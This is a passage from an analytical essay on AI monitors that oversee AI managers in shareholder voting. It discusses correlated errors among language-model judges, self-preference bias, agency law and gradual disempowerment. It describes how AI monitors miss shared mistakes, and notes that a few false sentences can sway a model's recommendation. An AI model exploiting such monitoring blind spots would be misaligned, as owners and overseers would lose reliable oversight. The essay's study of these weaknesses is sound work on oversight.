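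Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. For two systems that each miss 20%, the share that both miss is 4% plus 16% times the correlation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured such correlations in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) by asking models to choose the better of two answers when the right choice was known. The table applies some of their figures to the example.

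| Pair of systems | Correlation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4% |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 | 5% |
| Average pair among ten judges built from small open models | 0.21 | 7% |
| The second repeats half of the first's misses | 0.50 | 12% |
| Average pair among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 13% |
| Identical | 1 | 20% |

The three leading models come from three different companies, yet their errors overlap more than those of the pair in the invented example. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but any two were wrong together far more often than expected by chance.

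Adding more models of this kind doesn't help much. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

The formula gives 3.5 for the ten small judges and 1.4 for the three leading ones. With a correlation of 0.56, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The formula measures how much evidence the judges' agreement provides, not how accurate a majority vote will be. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, slightly better than their individual average of 92%.

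*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and also found that they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

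*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap on legal questions, which are closer to the work of reading proxy statements. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

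Comparing models in pairs can also understate the risk that they all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 maths questions, and all of them got the same 17 wrong. That is 5.2% of the questions, compared with the roughly 2% expected from the pairwise correlations. The number is small, and a few of those questions may have had faulty answer keys. But if every model misreads the same kind of pay plan, combining them won't catch the mistake.

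### Whether a different supplier helps

Owners could buy the monitor from a different company than the one that supplies the manager's AI, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Kim's team found that models from the same company overlap somewhat more, by 2 to 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42 and three Gemini models had 0.40, so using different suppliers did not lower the correlation.

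*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar mistakes than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Accuracy rose by 10 points when the second model's mistakes were least like the first's and by only 3 when they were most alike. The study covered just six combinations, but it suggests that owners should measure how much the models' mistakes overlap instead of assuming that models from different suppliers make different mistakes.

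Some pairs of models do seem nearly independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Its figures are for how far answers strayed from what each task required, so they aren't directly comparable with those above.

A fund could also pair a strong model with a weaker one that makes different mistakes. Suppose its main model gets 8% of yes-or-no questions about filings wrong, and a person reviews every question on which a second model disagrees. With Hossain's correlations, 1,000 questions would turn out roughly like this:

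| Second model | Both wrong, so nobody notices | The two disagree, so a person reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, correlation 0.56 | 48 | 65 |
| Wrong 34% of the time, correlation 0.07 | 36 | 348 |

The weaker model cuts unnoticed mistakes by a quarter but gives people five times as much to review. That might be worthwhile for merger votes but not for routine ballots.

Human monitors share errors too, though apparently fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three models, including GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The models are old, but the other studies suggest that newer models' errors overlap at least as much. Replacing a hundred human analysts with a hundred AI subscriptions could therefore reduce the number of independent opinions, even if each opinion improves.

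None of these studies used shareholder votes, which often have no correct answer. Models can differ enormously on such votes, as Llama and Qwen3 did without guidelines. Models may make the same factual mistakes but have quite different leanings. If so, adding a second model is a good way to discover that a recommendation depends on the model's leanings, but it will often miss cases where both have misread the filing.

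### Whether AI judges favour models like themselves

A monitor that favours its own kind would be a particular problem in a company run by an AI manager or where AI writes most of the documents. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored higher, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

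In a study by Goel's team, all nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the team controlled for the models' accuracy. Much of this may come from the judges' own errors rather than favouritism. As Kim and colleagues explain, a judge that has the wrong answer to a question will mark that answer as correct. It will also mark the right answer as wrong, so a weak monitor may penalise a strong AI manager for good decisions.

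More recent results disagree about how common the bias is:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. Each favoured its own, placing it on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Differences in quality didn't explain this.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own family, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a third was 2.8 points harsher on its own.
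- *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how safely models respond to children, found no strong pattern.

The bias seems to depend on the judge and the task, so owners should test for it. They could have the monitor judge the same business decision several times, each time with the reasons rewritten by a different model. If its verdict changes when a particular model writes the reasons, it is a poor choice for supervising that model.

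### Whose agent is it?

Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than economists do. The main American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so Proxy IQ is currently JPMorgan's legal tool rather than its agent. Kolt notes that the *Restatement* qualifies this rule with "at present", and that scholars disagree about whether it should change.

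Treating the AI as a tool keeps JPMorgan responsible for its mistakes, but it has a drawback for savers. A human agent normally needs the principal's consent, except in an emergency, to appoint another agent to help, but can use a tool without that consent.

Kolt uses agency law mainly to work out what we should want from AI agents. Human agents have to be loyal, stay within their authority and tell the principal what she would want to know. An AI voting agent that met these standards would tell an investor if the agent's supplier did business with the company whose shares it was voting, and would ask for her views on a merger instead of guessing them. The main reason for a general duty of loyalty is that she shouldn't have to foresee every such case in her instructions.

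Enforcing these duties is harder, because fines and disgrace do not deter software and an owner may find it expensive to switch off an agent on which the business depends. Kolt calls using AI agents to watch other AI agents "promising—though potentially perilous". The monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and people who trust the monitors may delegate more than they otherwise would. Even a perfect monitor would only find problems, and someone else would have to act on them.

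Another difficulty is that the user isn't the only one instructing the agent. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that an agent's developer has "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what it does. Lee calls such developers shadow principals, and thinks that agency law can't yet deal with them adequately but could adapt. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) extends the idea to platforms and advertisers. A free voting assistant in a broker's app might serve the investor, the broker, the developer and an advertiser at once.

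The gap between Llama and Qwen3 shows how large a developer's influence can be. An investor who asked either model how to vote, without giving it guidelines, would mostly get the leanings produced by Meta's or Alibaba's training. The companies may not have intended these leanings or even known about them. Detailed instructions can reduce this influence, as ISS's guidelines did with Qwen3.

Developers can have a direct interest in a vote too. A fund that asked Gemini about executive pay at Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be consulting a product of the company whose managers it was judging. This resembles ISS's conflict over consulting but is easier to test. The fund could submit the same pay plan under another company's name, with the identifying details changed, and see whether the advice changes.

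Kolt proposes that AI agents consider society's interests as well as the user's. His concern is reasonable, since an AI manager might raise profits by harming people outside the company. But in shareholder voting, this could bring back the shadow principal, because somebody has to decide what society's interests require on a climate proposal, and if the investor doesn't, the developer probably will. It seems better for the AI to refuse anything illegal and otherwise follow the investor's views about social costs.

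### The case for a cheap monitor

Most small owners have almost no voice now, so even a mediocre AI representative could be an improvement. Owners can also check an AI monitor in ways that nobody could check a human adviser. They can rerun it on last year's ballots, change one fact at a time, and compare its answers with those of people who studied the question for a week. They don't need to understand how it reaches its answers, just as Diamond's depositors don't need to understand lending. One good test of a widely used model would serve millions of owners across thousands of ballots, so each owner's share of the cost would be tiny.

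Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives "incorruptible", which is too strong, because a few false sentences can easily change a model's recommendation. But human intermediaries have conflicts of interest, and owners can run a thousand copies of an AI representative to find out what would corrupt it, which they can't do with a human adviser.

### The case that owners keep only the title

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system rebelling. They say the economy now serves people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because it can't run without their work and judgement. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. In the milder version of their scenario, people still own capital and may grow richer, but have less and less say in what the economy does.

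Shareholders could reach this point through a series of sensible decisions. Managers use AI to make faster and more complicated decisions, so owners need AI to follow them. Soon nobody on the owners' side can judge the monitor's work without another AI. A fund that still pays people to check has higher costs than its rivals and loses customers. Share prices may rise throughout, so owners see no reason to object. In Ferreira and Li's model, too, monitoring weakens even though everybody acts rationally and the AI does nothing wrong.

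The loss of skill may be the most serious part. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people for work that AI will soon take over. JPMorgan's voting specialists can check Proxy IQ because they learned the job without it. If JPMorgan doesn't train successors, in 20 years it may still have the formal right to overrule the system but no staff who know when to do so.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose influence. One can object that this is a long chain of assumptions, but much of it already holds for shareholders. Well before language models existed, savers were handing their votes to fund managers, who handed many of them to ISS.

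Savers therefore have little influence left to lose, while pension funds and large fund managers have more because their staff can judge a company for themselves. The same technology could give savers a little more control but make the institutions that act for them less capable.

Kulveit and colleagues include "AI delegates who can advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" among their suggested remedies, so they don't oppose AI representatives as such. The two sides disagree mainly about whether owners will be able to tell if a delegate represents them faithfully, and the answer may differ between monitors.

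### What would decide it in a given case

Owners need evidence that the monitor makes different mistakes from the manager's AI. They could plant 200 faults in old company records and give the records to both systems. If each system misses 40 and their errors are independent, they would miss about 8 of the same faults. If they miss 26 of the same faults, the correlation between their errors is about 0.56, and the monitor adds much less than its accuracy suggests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring this again whenever a model changes, so owners would need to run the test monthly if a supplier updates its model every month.

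Owners also need someone to check a random sample of the monitor's real decisions, and the monitor's supplier shouldn't choose that sample. If an expert examines 300 decisions and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. At $100 per decision, the check would cost $30,000, or three cents per saver in a fund with a million savers. No single saver would pay for it, so the fund or a regulator would have to arrange it. This is the old problem of shared costs on a much smaller scale.

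Owners should be able to tell from the monitor's instructions what it will do. "Maximise long-term value" is easy to read but gives little idea of how the monitor will vote on a particular pay plan. A fund could show 100 savers the instructions and ten past proposals, and ask them to predict how the monitor voted. If they do no better than people who haven't seen the instructions, publishing the instructions has given savers very little control.

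Finally, the owner must be able to dismiss the monitor without giving up the asset, which a saver can't do if she has to sell her fund to escape its AI. Switching monitors may achieve little even when it is free. If two monitors each make mistakes on 20% of decisions with a correlation of 0.56, the new one will repeat about 65% of the old one's mistakes. An owner who has lost confidence in one AI therefore needs alternatives other than another AI, such as voting her own shares or following guidelines written by an investor assembly.
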